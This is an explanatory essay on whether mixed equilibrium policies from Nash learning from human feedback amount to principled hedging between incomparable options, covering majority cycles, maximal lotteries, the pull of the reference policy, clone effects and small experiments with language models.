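# Do mixed equilibrium policies express principled hedging between incomparable options?

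## What are mixed equilibrium policies and incomparable options?

A mixed equilibrium policy is a rule by which a language model chooses its answers partly at random, with probabilities set so that no other rule beats it more than half the time in head-to-head comparisons. Such policies come from a family of training methods that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The idea of incomparable options comes from an older discussion in moral philosophy. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and yet they are not equally good. A model with a mixed policy can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, which raises the question of whether this is a sensible way to treat options that nobody can rank.

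A case small enough to check by hand comes from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Three annotators, the people whose comparisons supply the training data, rank three colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | green | blue |
| Second | blue | red | green |
| Third | green | blue | red |

Of three annotators, Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. The two-to-one majorities form a circle, called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle, even though each annotator's own ranking is consistent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues drew 2,048 simulated comparisons from a population with such circular preferences and used them to train copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, to name a favourite colour. One training method produced a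 model that names each colour about a third of the time, while the standard method produced one that always names the same colour, which happened to be green in that run.

The probability of one third might give each annotator an equal share of the answer, since each ranks a different colour first. It might reflect that no colour is best, or it might just be the chance of picking each colour in a random draw. We can't tell which from the number alone, so the first thing to look at is how training produces it.

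### From pairwise choices to a single score

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A pure policy always gives the same response to a prompt, while a mixed policy assigns positive probability to two or more responses. The model that always names green follows a pure policy, at least for that prompt.

Training uses a preference model, a function P(A over B) that gives the share of people, or of judgments, that prefer response A to response B. The margin is P(A over B) minus P(B over A). Here P(red over blue) is two thirds, so red's margin over blue is one third. A preference model doesn't distinguish a population in which six people in ten firmly prefer A from one in which everybody wavers and chooses A six times in ten, because P(A over B) is 60% in both.

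The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reduces these comparisons to scores. Engineers first fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response one number, to the annotators' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted split depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give an even split, and a gap of 0.69 gives a split of two to one. In a second stage, the engineers adjust the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference policy, the model before preference training.

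Majority cycles do not fit this scheme. To match the three annotators, red would need a score 0.69 above blue, and blue a score 0.69 above green. Red would then score 1.39 above green, and the formula would predict that red beats green four to one, when green actually beats red two to one. No other scores would work, because red would have to score above blue, blue above green, and green above red. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a population's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Most theoretical work on RLHF nevertheless relies on formulas of the Bradley-Terry type, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and so assumes a consistent order whether or not the annotators' preferences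 have one.

The fitting procedure still returns scores when the preferences form a cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their average win rate against a randomly drawn rival, as the Borda count voting rule would. Each colour wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three average one half and should get the same score. But a real dataset never balances exactly, so one colour scores slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score chooses that colour nearly every time. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this kind of tie-breaking entirely arbitrary, since it depends on noise in the data. A strong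 penalty reduces the effect, but only by keeping the model close to how often it chose each colour before it was trained on the annotators' comparisons.

### The game and its value

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) leaves out the score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the preference model, which takes two responses at once and can therefore represent a cycle, and look for a policy that holds its own against every rival. Let P(π over π′) be the win rate of policy π against policy π′: draw one response from each, and take the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers the first. The objective is then

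maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

The chosen policy is the one whose most damaging rival does it the least damage.

In the colour example, "always red" does worst against "always green", winning a third of the time. A policy that outputs red half the time and the other two colours a quarter of the time each does better, but still scores only about 46% against "always green", counting a tie as half a win. A policy that outputs each colour a third of the time scores exactly one half. Against "always green", it wins two thirds of the comparisons when it outputs blue, wins one third when it outputs red, and ties when it outputs green. Its average score is the same against "always red" and "always blue", and therefore against every mixture of the three colours, because the score against a mixture is an average of the scores against each colour.

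The best win rate a policy can guarantee is always one half, not just in this example. No policy can guarantee more, because the rival can copy it, and a policy wins half the time against its own copy. Proving that some policy guarantees one half is harder and needs the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let v be the highest win rate the first player can guarantee. Both players have the same policies to choose from, so the second player can also guarantee v. Since their win rates add up to one, the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first is 1 − v. By the minimax theorem, this equals the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, provided the players may randomize. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

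A policy that solves the problem is a minimax winner, meaning that on average it wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players adopt it, neither gains by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The second player exists only for training, and a single policy is deployed.

This guarantee covers only averages over many draws of responses and judges. Whatever colour the model names, there is another that two of the three annotators would have preferred. This is because Ana, Bob and Carla have no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers in every pairwise comparison. Where one exists, the minimax winner gives it all the probability.

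As in RLHF, engineers usually add a penalty to the game for each player's distance from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this modified game has exactly one equilibrium. The probabilities in that equilibrium depend on the reference policy as well as the annotators' preferences, so a deployed model's mixture may differ from the one the preferences alone would give.

### One solution under several names

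Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace this solution to the mathematician Germain Kreweras's 1965 paper on elections and to Peter Fishburn's independent and more detailed work on the same subject in 1984. The Marquis de Condorcet had shown in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle, leaving no winner. Kreweras and Fishburn saw that there is still a winner if voters may choose a lottery over the candidates. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is zero or more. A margin of zero is a win rate of one half, so a maximal lottery over responses is the same thing as a minimax winner. Between 1992 and 2010, political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists each rediscovered maximal lotteries or a close variant.

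The variants differ in how they weigh majorities, which can change the probabilities. Kreweras counted only which option wins each pairwise vote, so a majority of 51% weighed as much as one of 90%. Fishburn allowed a range of ways to weigh majorities, and the version that NLHF approximates uses the size of the margin. The choice of variant makes no difference for the three colours because all three margins are equal.

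Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) brought the idea into machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly tries two actions and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine can interleave two rankings of web pages and see which gets more clicks. Earlier work had mostly assumed that some action beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues doubted this, since a population of users can have circular preferences even if no single user does. They proposed aiming instead for a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. They called it the von Neumann winner, after John von Neumann, whose theorem guarantees that one exists.

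The step to RLHF came in 2023. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Yuanhao Wang and coauthors with the first theoretical treatment, and at the end of that year Munos and colleagues circulated the paper that named NLHF and tested it on a text-summarizing task. Their method trains the current policy against a blend of itself and earlier versions of the model, and uses the preference model's output for each pair of responses as the reward. In 2024 Swamy and colleagues simplified the procedure. They proved that a single policy can train against itself because the game is symmetric. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is its win rate. This self-play method gave the colours a third each. Their paper uses the term "minimax winner", but voting theorists also use "minimax" for a rule of Simpson and Kramer that selects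 a single candidate, the one whose worst defeat is mildest, rather than a lottery over candidates.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the NLHF objective yields the maximal lottery if annotators who are indifferent between two responses choose either with equal probability. Halpern and colleagues state that the match is exact when the prompt is fixed, the set of candidate responses is finite and there is no penalty.

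### Options without a ranking

The discussion so far concerns a group whose members each know what they prefer, but philosophers who write about incomparability usually start with one person who does not. Their standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French forces and staying home with his mother. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that better information would not obviously have helped. The student might have known exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still have found neither option better.

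Perhaps, then, the two courses were equally good. The small-improvement test is a way to check. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, runs it on a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and judge that neither is better. Now somebody adds whipped cream to the pie, and the pie with cream tastes better than the pie without. If pie and sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would have to beat the sorbet as well, because things that are equally good can stand in for one another in any comparison. But you may well taste again and find that it does not beat the sorbet. In that case pie and sorbet were never equal. In general form:

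1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The options must be compared on the same consideration throughout, whether that is taste or overall worth as a career. Otherwise the improvement may add something irrelevant to the first comparison. Wang applies the test to the student by asking whether a slightly larger contribution to the fight would have settled the matter. If it would not, his options were not equal. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, find hints of this reasoning in Leonard Savage's 1954 work on decision theory. Joseph Raz made the argument familiar in 1986 with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and Chang later named it.

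Options that pass the test are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable, but Chang reserves that word for goods that have no common unit of measurement. Goods without a common unit can still be ranked. A lifetime's achievement is plainly better than a slice of pie, even though nobody can state how many slices it is worth.

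The test rules out indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two options regards them as equally good, like two identical banknotes, so adding a penny to one decides the choice. There are several rival explanations for cases where a small improvement doesn't decide the choice.

One view is that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. It is then false that either is better and false that they are equal. Chang proposes instead that the options are on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par are comparable and differ in value, but the difference favours neither. Defenders of vagueness, of whom John Broome is the most influential, do without a fourth relation. They hold that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so for some pairs it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

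In cases of plain uncertainty, by contrast, one option is better or the two are equal, but the chooser does not know which. A small minority of philosophers hold that all supposedly unranked options are cases of uncertainty. Chang's dessert example is meant to counter this view, since people are normally the authority on what tastes better to them. It is less clear that anyone has the same authority over a choice like the student's.

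The test does not distinguish between these explanations. Espinoza (2008) pointed out in *The small improvement argument* that if vagueness makes it indeterminate which of two options is better, it may well remain indeterminate after a slight improvement to one of them. Ignorance has a similar effect, since someone who cannot tell whether A is better than B often cannot tell whether A+ is better than B either.

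### Three ways to read the third

The student's problem can easily arise for a language model. For example, a user might ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick father. Annotators compare an answer that recommends going with one that recommends staying, and the preference model turns their choices into percentages. If training then produces a mixed policy, there are three main ways to interpret its probabilities.

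One reading treats the mixture as a fair compromise between people, or between the values they hold, so each colour's third is its share. Munos and colleagues believe that, in a case with three types of people and three responses, a near-even mixture is more aligned with the diversity of human preferences than any single response would be. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, and Swamy and colleagues expect that it never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. Whether this reading holds depends on whose preferences the probabilities follow and how often each person gets an answer they wanted.

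On the second reading, the mixture is a fitting response to unranked options. The reasons do not single out any colour as best, so the model commits to none, and its randomness is a principled hedge. This is a claim about the options, so it would have to hold even if a single annotator had supplied all the judgments. It also requires a view of what one may do with unranked options. Chang, for example, allows a coin toss between equally good options but thinks that parity calls for commitment.

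The mixture may instead be an arbitrary coin toss that leaves the conflict unresolved. On this reading, the one-third probabilities are only the solution to a game about win rates. Nobody has weighed red against green, and a user who asks once gets one colour, with no sign that the model was equally likely to name another.

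## When does an equilibrium policy mix, and what sets the probabilities?

NLHF training does not always produce a mixed policy. Liu and colleagues proved that, when no two responses tie, the minimax winner is mixed if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. This result applies to the game without a penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

If "always A" is a minimax winner, A wins at least half of its comparisons with every other response. If there are no ties, it wins more than half, so A is a Condorcet winner. Now suppose A is a Condorcet winner and some policy gives the other responses a total probability of q. Against "always A", that policy ties when it outputs A and wins less than half the time when it outputs anything else, so its win rate is below one half unless q is zero.

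For the same reason, a mixed solution needs at least three responses. If a policy mixed only A and B, and a majority preferred A to B, "always A" would beat it.

Disagreement among annotators is therefore not enough to make an equilibrium policy mix. Suppose the model has only two possible answers for the user who has to choose between a job abroad and a sick father, and 51% of annotators prefer "go" while 49% prefer "stay". A policy that gives each answer half the time wins only 49.5% of its comparisons with "always go", and a policy that copies the 51 to 49 split also wins about 49.5%. Only "always go" reaches one half, so "go" gets all the probability. If two annotators in every hundred switched from "go" to "stay", "stay" would get all of it.

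If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the preferences must contain a cycle. But a cycle can also exist among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Three of them form a cycle, but majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer the fourth to each of the three. The equilibrium policy therefore gives the fourth response all the probability, despite the cycle.

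### Which responses get nothing

Only cycles among the top responses matter. Social choice theorists call these responses the Smith set, which is the smallest group such that a majority prefers each member to each response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the example of Ana, Bob and Carla, the Smith set contains all three colours.

A minimax winner never gives probability to a response outside the Smith set. To see why, suppose that a policy did so with probability q, and let it play against a rival that uses the same mixture but leaves out the outside responses. When the policy outputs a member of the Smith set, it does exactly as well as the rival, so it wins half the time. When it outputs an outside response, it wins less than half the time, because a majority prefers whatever the rival outputs. Overall the policy loses, so it was not a minimax winner.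 (If it used outside responses only, any single member of the Smith set would beat it.)

This can exclude an annotator's first choice. Suppose Ana now ranks grey first, followed by red, blue and green in their old order, while Bob and Carla rank grey last. Every other colour then beats grey by two votes to one, so grey is outside the Smith set and gets zero probability. Red still gets a probability of one third, although it is no longer anyone's first choice.

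Being in the Smith set does not guarantee a response a positive probability either. Liu and colleagues describe four responses, all in the Smith set. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The fourth beats the first but loses to the second and third. Every win is by two to one. The only equilibrium policy gives the first three responses a probability of one third each and the fourth zero, because the fourth wins only four ninths of its comparisons with that mixture.

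### The weights in a three-way cycle

With three responses in a cycle, a simple rule gives the probabilities. Let majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and write m(AB), m(BC) and m(CA) for the three margins, all of them positive. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The policy's expected margins against the three pure policies are

- against "always A": c × m(CA) − b × m(AB)
- against "always B": a × m(AB) − c × m(BC)
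- against "always C": b × m(BC) − a × m(CA)

None of these may be negative, or the policy would lose to that rival. Their average, weighted by a, b and c, is the policy's expected margin against its own copy, which is zero. Since all three probabilities are positive, each line must equal zero. Solving the equations gives

a : b : c = m(BC) : m(CA) : m(AB)

So each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

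Suppose that 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. The margins are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, with a sum of 0.5. A gets 0.2/0.5, or 40%, B gets 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and C gets 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The win rates confirm this:

- against "always A": 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.5
- against "always B": 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.5
- against "always C": 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.5

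Now let A become more popular. If 70% prefer A to B and nothing else changes, m(AB) rises to 0.4 and the sum of the margins to 0.7. A's probability falls to 2/7, about 29%, B's falls to 1/7, about 14%, and C's rises to 4/7, about 57%. These are the new win rates:

- against "always A": (2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.55) / 7 = 0.5
- against "always B": (2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.40) / 7 = 0.5
- against "always C": (2 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.50) / 7 = 0.5

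A's probability falls because the policy must not lose to a rival that always outputs A. Under the new preferences, the old mixture of 40%, 20% and 40% would win only 48% of its comparisons with that rival. Only C beats A, so the policy has to output C more often.

Twenty annotators are enough to produce these majorities. The only change in the table below is that the two annotators who ranked B first and A second now rank A first and B second.

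| Ranking, best first | Annotators before | Annotators after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 |

The next table compares each response's share of first choices with its probability.

| | First choices before | Probability before | First choices after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 40% | 45% | 29% |
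| B | 35% | 20% | 25% | 14% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 30% | 57% |

Two annotators move A into first place, which makes the policy output A less often. C gains 17 percentage points, although no annotator changes their opinion of it. The probabilities in such a mixture therefore don't measure support. Someone who saw only the final policy might conclude that C was the most popular answer, although fewer annotators rank it first than rank A first. This doesn't settle whether such probabilities can be fair, because fairness need not require them to be proportional to support.

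The same thing happens in the example that Munos and colleagues use to argue that the equilibrium respects diversity. Their population has three types of people, each with a preference between only two of the three responses. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first type makes up 23.3% of the population and the others 38.3% each, the equilibrium gives 38.3% each to responses 1 and 2 and 23.3% to response 3. Response 2 therefore gets more than response 3, even though a smaller group favours it. This mismatch disappears when the three groups are equal in size, because each response then gets a third.

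The probabilities do not show how strong the majorities are either. Only the ratios between the margins matter, so majorities of 51%, 51% and 50.5% would give the same probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% as majorities of 60%, 60% and 55%.

The equilibrium changes smoothly with the population as long as the cycle lasts, but it jumps at the edge of a cycle. Munos and colleagues also count the smoothness in its favour, because a policy trained on a reward model can jump from one response to another. Suppose again that 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, but that only 50.1% prefer C to A. The equilibrium then gives A and C nearly 50% each and B about 0.5%. If the share preferring C to A falls by 0.2 percentage points, 50.1% prefer A to C and A becomes a Condorcet winner. A then gets all the probability, and C drops from nearly 50% to zero.

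At the exact tie between A and C, any mixture of the two that gives A at least half the probability solves the game. Multiple solutions like these require a coincidence in the data. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the solution is always unique when an odd number of voters rank all the options without ties.

### The pull of the reference policy

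The penalty for moving away from the reference policy changes these probabilities. In the version of Munos and colleagues, the first player maximises, and the second minimises,

P(π over π′) − t × KL(π, reference) + t × KL(π′, reference)

Here t is the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy produces. The formula for the equilibrium appears in Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*:

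π(y) is proportional to reference(y) × exp(P(y over π) / t)

The equilibrium policy raises or lowers each response's reference probability according to that response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. The policy appears on both sides of the equation that defines it, so a computer generally has to search for the solution.

With two responses the formula simplifies. If the policy outputs A with probability p, A's win rate against it is p/2 + (1 − p) × P(A over B), and B's is p × P(B over A) + (1 − p)/2. The difference between the two is P(A over B) − 1/2, whatever p is. Therefore

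odds of A over B = reference odds × exp((P(A over B) − 1/2) / t)

Suppose annotators prefer A by 60 to 40. The exponential is exp(1), or about 2.7, when t is 0.1, and exp(10), or about 22,000, when t is 0.01. The table shows A's probability for two reference policies, one that outputs A half the time and one that outputs it a tenth of the time.

| Annotators' split | Reference 50%, t = 0.1 | Reference 50%, t = 0.01 | Reference 10%, t = 0.1 | Reference 10%, t = 0.01 |
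|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 51 to 49 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 10.9% | 23.2% |
| 60 to 40 | 73.1% | 99.995% | 23.2% | 99.96% |

So a penalised policy can mix two responses even when there is no cycle. A model that recommends going in 73% of its answers might have learned from a 60 to 40 majority with a stronger penalty or from a 51 to 49 majority with a weaker one. Liu and colleagues remark that t is typically small in practice, which brings the policy closer to the unpenalised solution, but how small t must be depends on the split. With t at 0.01, the policy almost always gives the majority's preferred response if the split is 60 to 40, but still mixes the two responses if it is 51 to 49.

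An exact tie leaves the odds where they were in the reference policy, however weak the penalty. If annotators are evenly divided between "go" and "stay", a model that recommended going nine times in ten before preference training will still do so afterwards. A tie in the data doesn't show that anybody was torn, since it may come from two equal camps with firm preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely in their proof on indifferent annotators choosing at random. They consider this a reasonable assumption if the order of the two responses is also random, so that a habit of choosing the first one does not distort the count.

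The penalty also shifts the weights in a cycle. With the earlier majorities of 60%, 60% and 55%, A, B and C have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% without a penalty. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, solving the formula numerically gives about 42%, 21% and 37% when t is 0.01. When t is 0.1, it gives about 39%, 31% and 30%, so B is slightly more likely than C instead of half as likely.

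### Other payoffs, and why none matches a target

The game can use payoffs other than the win rate. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games where engineers apply some function g to each preference, so the first player receives g(P(A over B)) when it outputs A against B. They assume that there are no ties. The second and third results below also assume that g has no sudden jump at one half.

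| Guarantee | Condition on g |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | g(x) is below g(1/2) when x is below one half, and at least g(1/2) when x is above it |
| In addition, the policy mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | g(x) + g(1 − x) is at least 2 × g(1/2) |
| In addition, only the Smith set gets probability | g(x) + g(1 − x) equals 2 × g(1/2) |

Under the last condition, a win by a given majority must add as much to the payoff as a loss by the same majority subtracts. The plain win rate and the logarithm of the odds, log(x / (1 − x)), both meet this condition. The logarithm of the odds also reproduces the ordinary RLHF objective when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers has a jump at one half, but Shi and colleagues show separately that its equilibrium policy also mixes and stays within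 the Smith set.

A payoff that counts losses double can go wrong by making the solution a response that loses to every other response by majority. Suppose that three responses form a cycle with 60 to 40 majorities, and that a fourth loses to each of them by 51 to 49. A win scores its distance from one half, and a loss scores minus twice that distance. An equal mixture of the three cyclic responses then scores (0 + 0.1 − 0.2) / 3, or about −0.033, against any one of them. Always choosing the fourth response never scores worse than −0.02, so that is the solution.

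Such an imbalance can arise by accident. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee that P(A over B) and P(B over A) sum to one. Training on such a model may produce a policy that gives probability to responses outside the Smith set. The first condition in the table is easier to meet, because a preference model can get every percentage wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as each is on the correct side of 50%.

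Payoffs that satisfy all three conditions can still give different probabilities. For majorities of 60%, 60% and 55%, the win rate gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the log-odds payoff gives almost the same. Counting only which option wins each comparison gives a third each, while cubing the margins gives about 47%, 6% and 47%. With the same annotators holding the same opinions, B's probability ranges from 6% to 33% depending on which payoff engineers choose.

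One argument for using the margins as they stand is that they satisfy population-consistency, a requirement Brandl and Brandt consider. It says that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together should choose it too. Cubed margins violate this requirement. The argument concerns how a voting rule should behave when electorates merge, and it gives no independent reason to think that 20% is the right probability for B.

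Preference matching, as Shi and colleagues call it, would require a payoff that makes the policy's probabilities match the split of opinion, so that a 51 to 49 division produces a 51 to 49 policy. When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the natural target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. The ratio between two responses' probabilities then equals the ratio in which annotators divide between them. The plain game cannot reach this target, because Bradley-Terry preferences contain no cycle and the top response gets all the probability.

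Changing the payoff does not help. Shi and colleagues considered payoffs that are constant when both players output the same response and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, since pairwise comparisons can reveal that ratio. They proved that no such payoff makes the target the only solution for every possible target. If the target is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every response. They therefore take five or more responses, move a tiny amount of target probability from one to another, and require the payoffs to stay equal. No smooth function can satisfy the resulting equations and also keep the solution unique for every target.

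An exception arises if the payoff is allowed to depend on n, the number of possible responses. The first player's payoff then falls by the target probability of the rival's response divided by the target probability of its own, and rises by n when the two responses are identical. This works in theory, but for a language model n is enormous and unknown.

The proof also leaves out games with a penalty. With log-odds payoffs, a penalty of strength 1 and a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, the equilibrium formula yields the Bradley-Terry target exactly. But a real reference policy is a trained language model, which gives responses very different probabilities, and the equilibrium would also depend on those probabilities.

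### Duplicate and near-duplicate answers

A colour is a single word, but a recommendation to stay with a sick father can be worded in thousands of ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are common in training data because a language model's outputs concentrate around a few kinds of answer, each of which has many wordings. A policy assigns probabilities to wordings, so we need to know whether the number of wordings affects an answer's total probability.

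Under maximal lotteries, adding exact clones of an option does not change the probabilities of the other options. Voting theorists call a group of options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Brandl and Brandt call a rule cloning-consistent if adding clones leaves the probability of every other option unchanged. Composition-consistency also requires that each clone's share of the group's total probability depend only on how voters rank the clones against each other. They proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition-consistency and population-consistency, given a few milder conditions.

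Suppose red comes in two shades, crimson and scarlet, which Ana, Bob and Carla each rank next to each other. If two of the three prefer crimson, crimson gets all of red's one-third probability and scarlet gets none. If red instead came in three shades whose majority preferences formed a cycle, each shade would get one-ninth. Blue and green keep their thirds in both cases.

Reward models lack this protection. Suppose red enters the comparisons twice, as two identical responses, and each colour's win rate is averaged over all four entries, with a comparison against itself or its copy counting as half a win. Green now averages 54%, red 50% and blue 46%. Green moves ahead because it beats red, which now fills two of the four entries. Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by this average, so the model would learn to answer green merely because red was entered twice.

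Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward-model training also has this weakness for near-duplicates, such as two answers that differ by one synonym. They also had language models annotate two sets of answers to a single prompt, one of which contained extra near-copies. The copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than those of a corrected method, which gives less weight to responses that resemble many others.

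Near-duplicate responses are also a problem for the equilibrium policy. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-duplicate can change a maximal lottery, however close the resemblance. Suppose that 50.05% of annotators prefer "go" to "stay", so "go" gets all the probability. A second, slightly different wording of "go" is then added. If 50.1% prefer the new wording to the old one, but 50.05% prefer "stay" to the new wording, the three responses form a cycle. By the rule for three-way cycles, each wording of "go" gets 25% and "stay" gets 50%, so a trivial rewording has moved half the probability from "go" to "stay".

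This requires a near-tie between the two recommendations. If 60% preferred "go" in either wording, "stay" would get nothing however many variants there were. The division between the wordings would still be fragile, since a wording that 50.1% prefer to the other would get all the probability. A penalty softens both effects. When t is 0.01, a difference this small has little effect, and the wordings divide their total probability roughly as the reference policy did. For exact duplicates, which have equal win rates, the equilibrium formula gives exactly the reference policy's proportions.

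A mixed policy can therefore give the same recommendation every time. Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties, any mixed policy includes at least three responses, but these may all be wordings of "stay" that form a cycle and beat every other response. To find out how often a model recommends going or staying, one has to group the responses by recommendation and add up the probabilities in each group.

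## Do trained language models end up with such mixtures?

The colour experiment is the most direct test of whether training reaches the mixture the theory predicts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues started with three copies of Gemma 2 that had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained one copy as a reward model, another on that model's scores, and the third by self-play. The prompt supplied the start of the answer, so the model only had to add one word. For each of the 2,048 comparisons, a program picked two colours and a member of the simulated population at random, and recorded which colour that member ranked higher.

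They also ran two cases without circular preferences. In one, two people out of five ranked red first, green second and blue third, while the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has a higher average win rate (70%) than blue (60%). In the other case, the same five people chose between only red and blue.

| Simulated population | Reward-based training | Self-play training |
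|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | red nearly always | blue nearly always |
| The same five people, without green | blue nearly always | blue nearly always |
| Three equal groups with circular preferences | green every time | each colour about a third of the time |

Self-play came close to the minimax winner in all three cases, but the circular case is a weak test of the exact probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave the self-play model a bonus for varied output and made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colours. Both measures favour equal probabilities, which are also the correct solution for this population. These measures don't fully explain the results, since self-play still gave blue nearly all the probability when blue was the Condorcet winner. A population with unequal margins would have been a better test. With majorities of 60%, 60% and 55%,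 for example, the correct probabilities would have been 40%, 20% and 40%, while a bonus for variety would still have favoured equal ones.

Swamy and colleagues had already run such a test, though without a language model. Three groups of varying sizes ranked three options. Self-play came very close to the exact minimax winner across the group sizes, whereas training with a reward model chose a single option.

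The colour experiment also avoided some difficulties of ordinary training by having no penalty for moving away from the reference policy and by taking the win rates directly from the dataset instead of estimating them with a preference model. So self-play can bring a small language model to a mixture when the preferences contain a cycle and there are only three possible answers, each a single word. How often a model would have to mix in practice depends on how often real preferences leave no Condorcet winner.

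### Cycles in theory

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population's make-up is the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew make-ups at random and found that about 6% produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact value for a large electorate as one in sixteen.

Cycles become almost unavoidable in Liu and colleagues' model as the number of responses grows. If three or more annotators independently rank n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle can sit below a Condorcet winner, but the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero. For m annotators, it shrinks in proportion to

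n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. The rate is 1/√n for three annotators, n^(−2/3) for five, and 1/n for any even number.

A rough calculation with three annotators who rank n responses completely at random shows where 1/√n comes from. A response is the Condorcet winner if no rival ranks above it in two of the three rankings. If it sits a fraction u of the way down each ranking, a given rival ranks above it in any particular two with probability u², so about n × u² rivals do. That number is small only if u is no larger than about 1/√n. A given response ranks that high in all three rankings with probability of about (1/√n)³, and any of the n responses might do so, so the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is about n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n. Ignoring a constant factor, that is one in ten for 100 responses and one in a hundred for 10,000.

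Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator builds a strict ranking from the top down, picking each response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights lie between two fixed bounds, however many responses there are. These bounds rule out a response that is overwhelmingly better than a growing set of alternatives, such as the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

The result also depends heavily on keeping the number of annotators fixed as the number of responses grows. In an unlimited population with these weights, the share that prefers one response to another equals the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the population as a whole has no cycle. The cycles come from small panels that differ from the population by chance.

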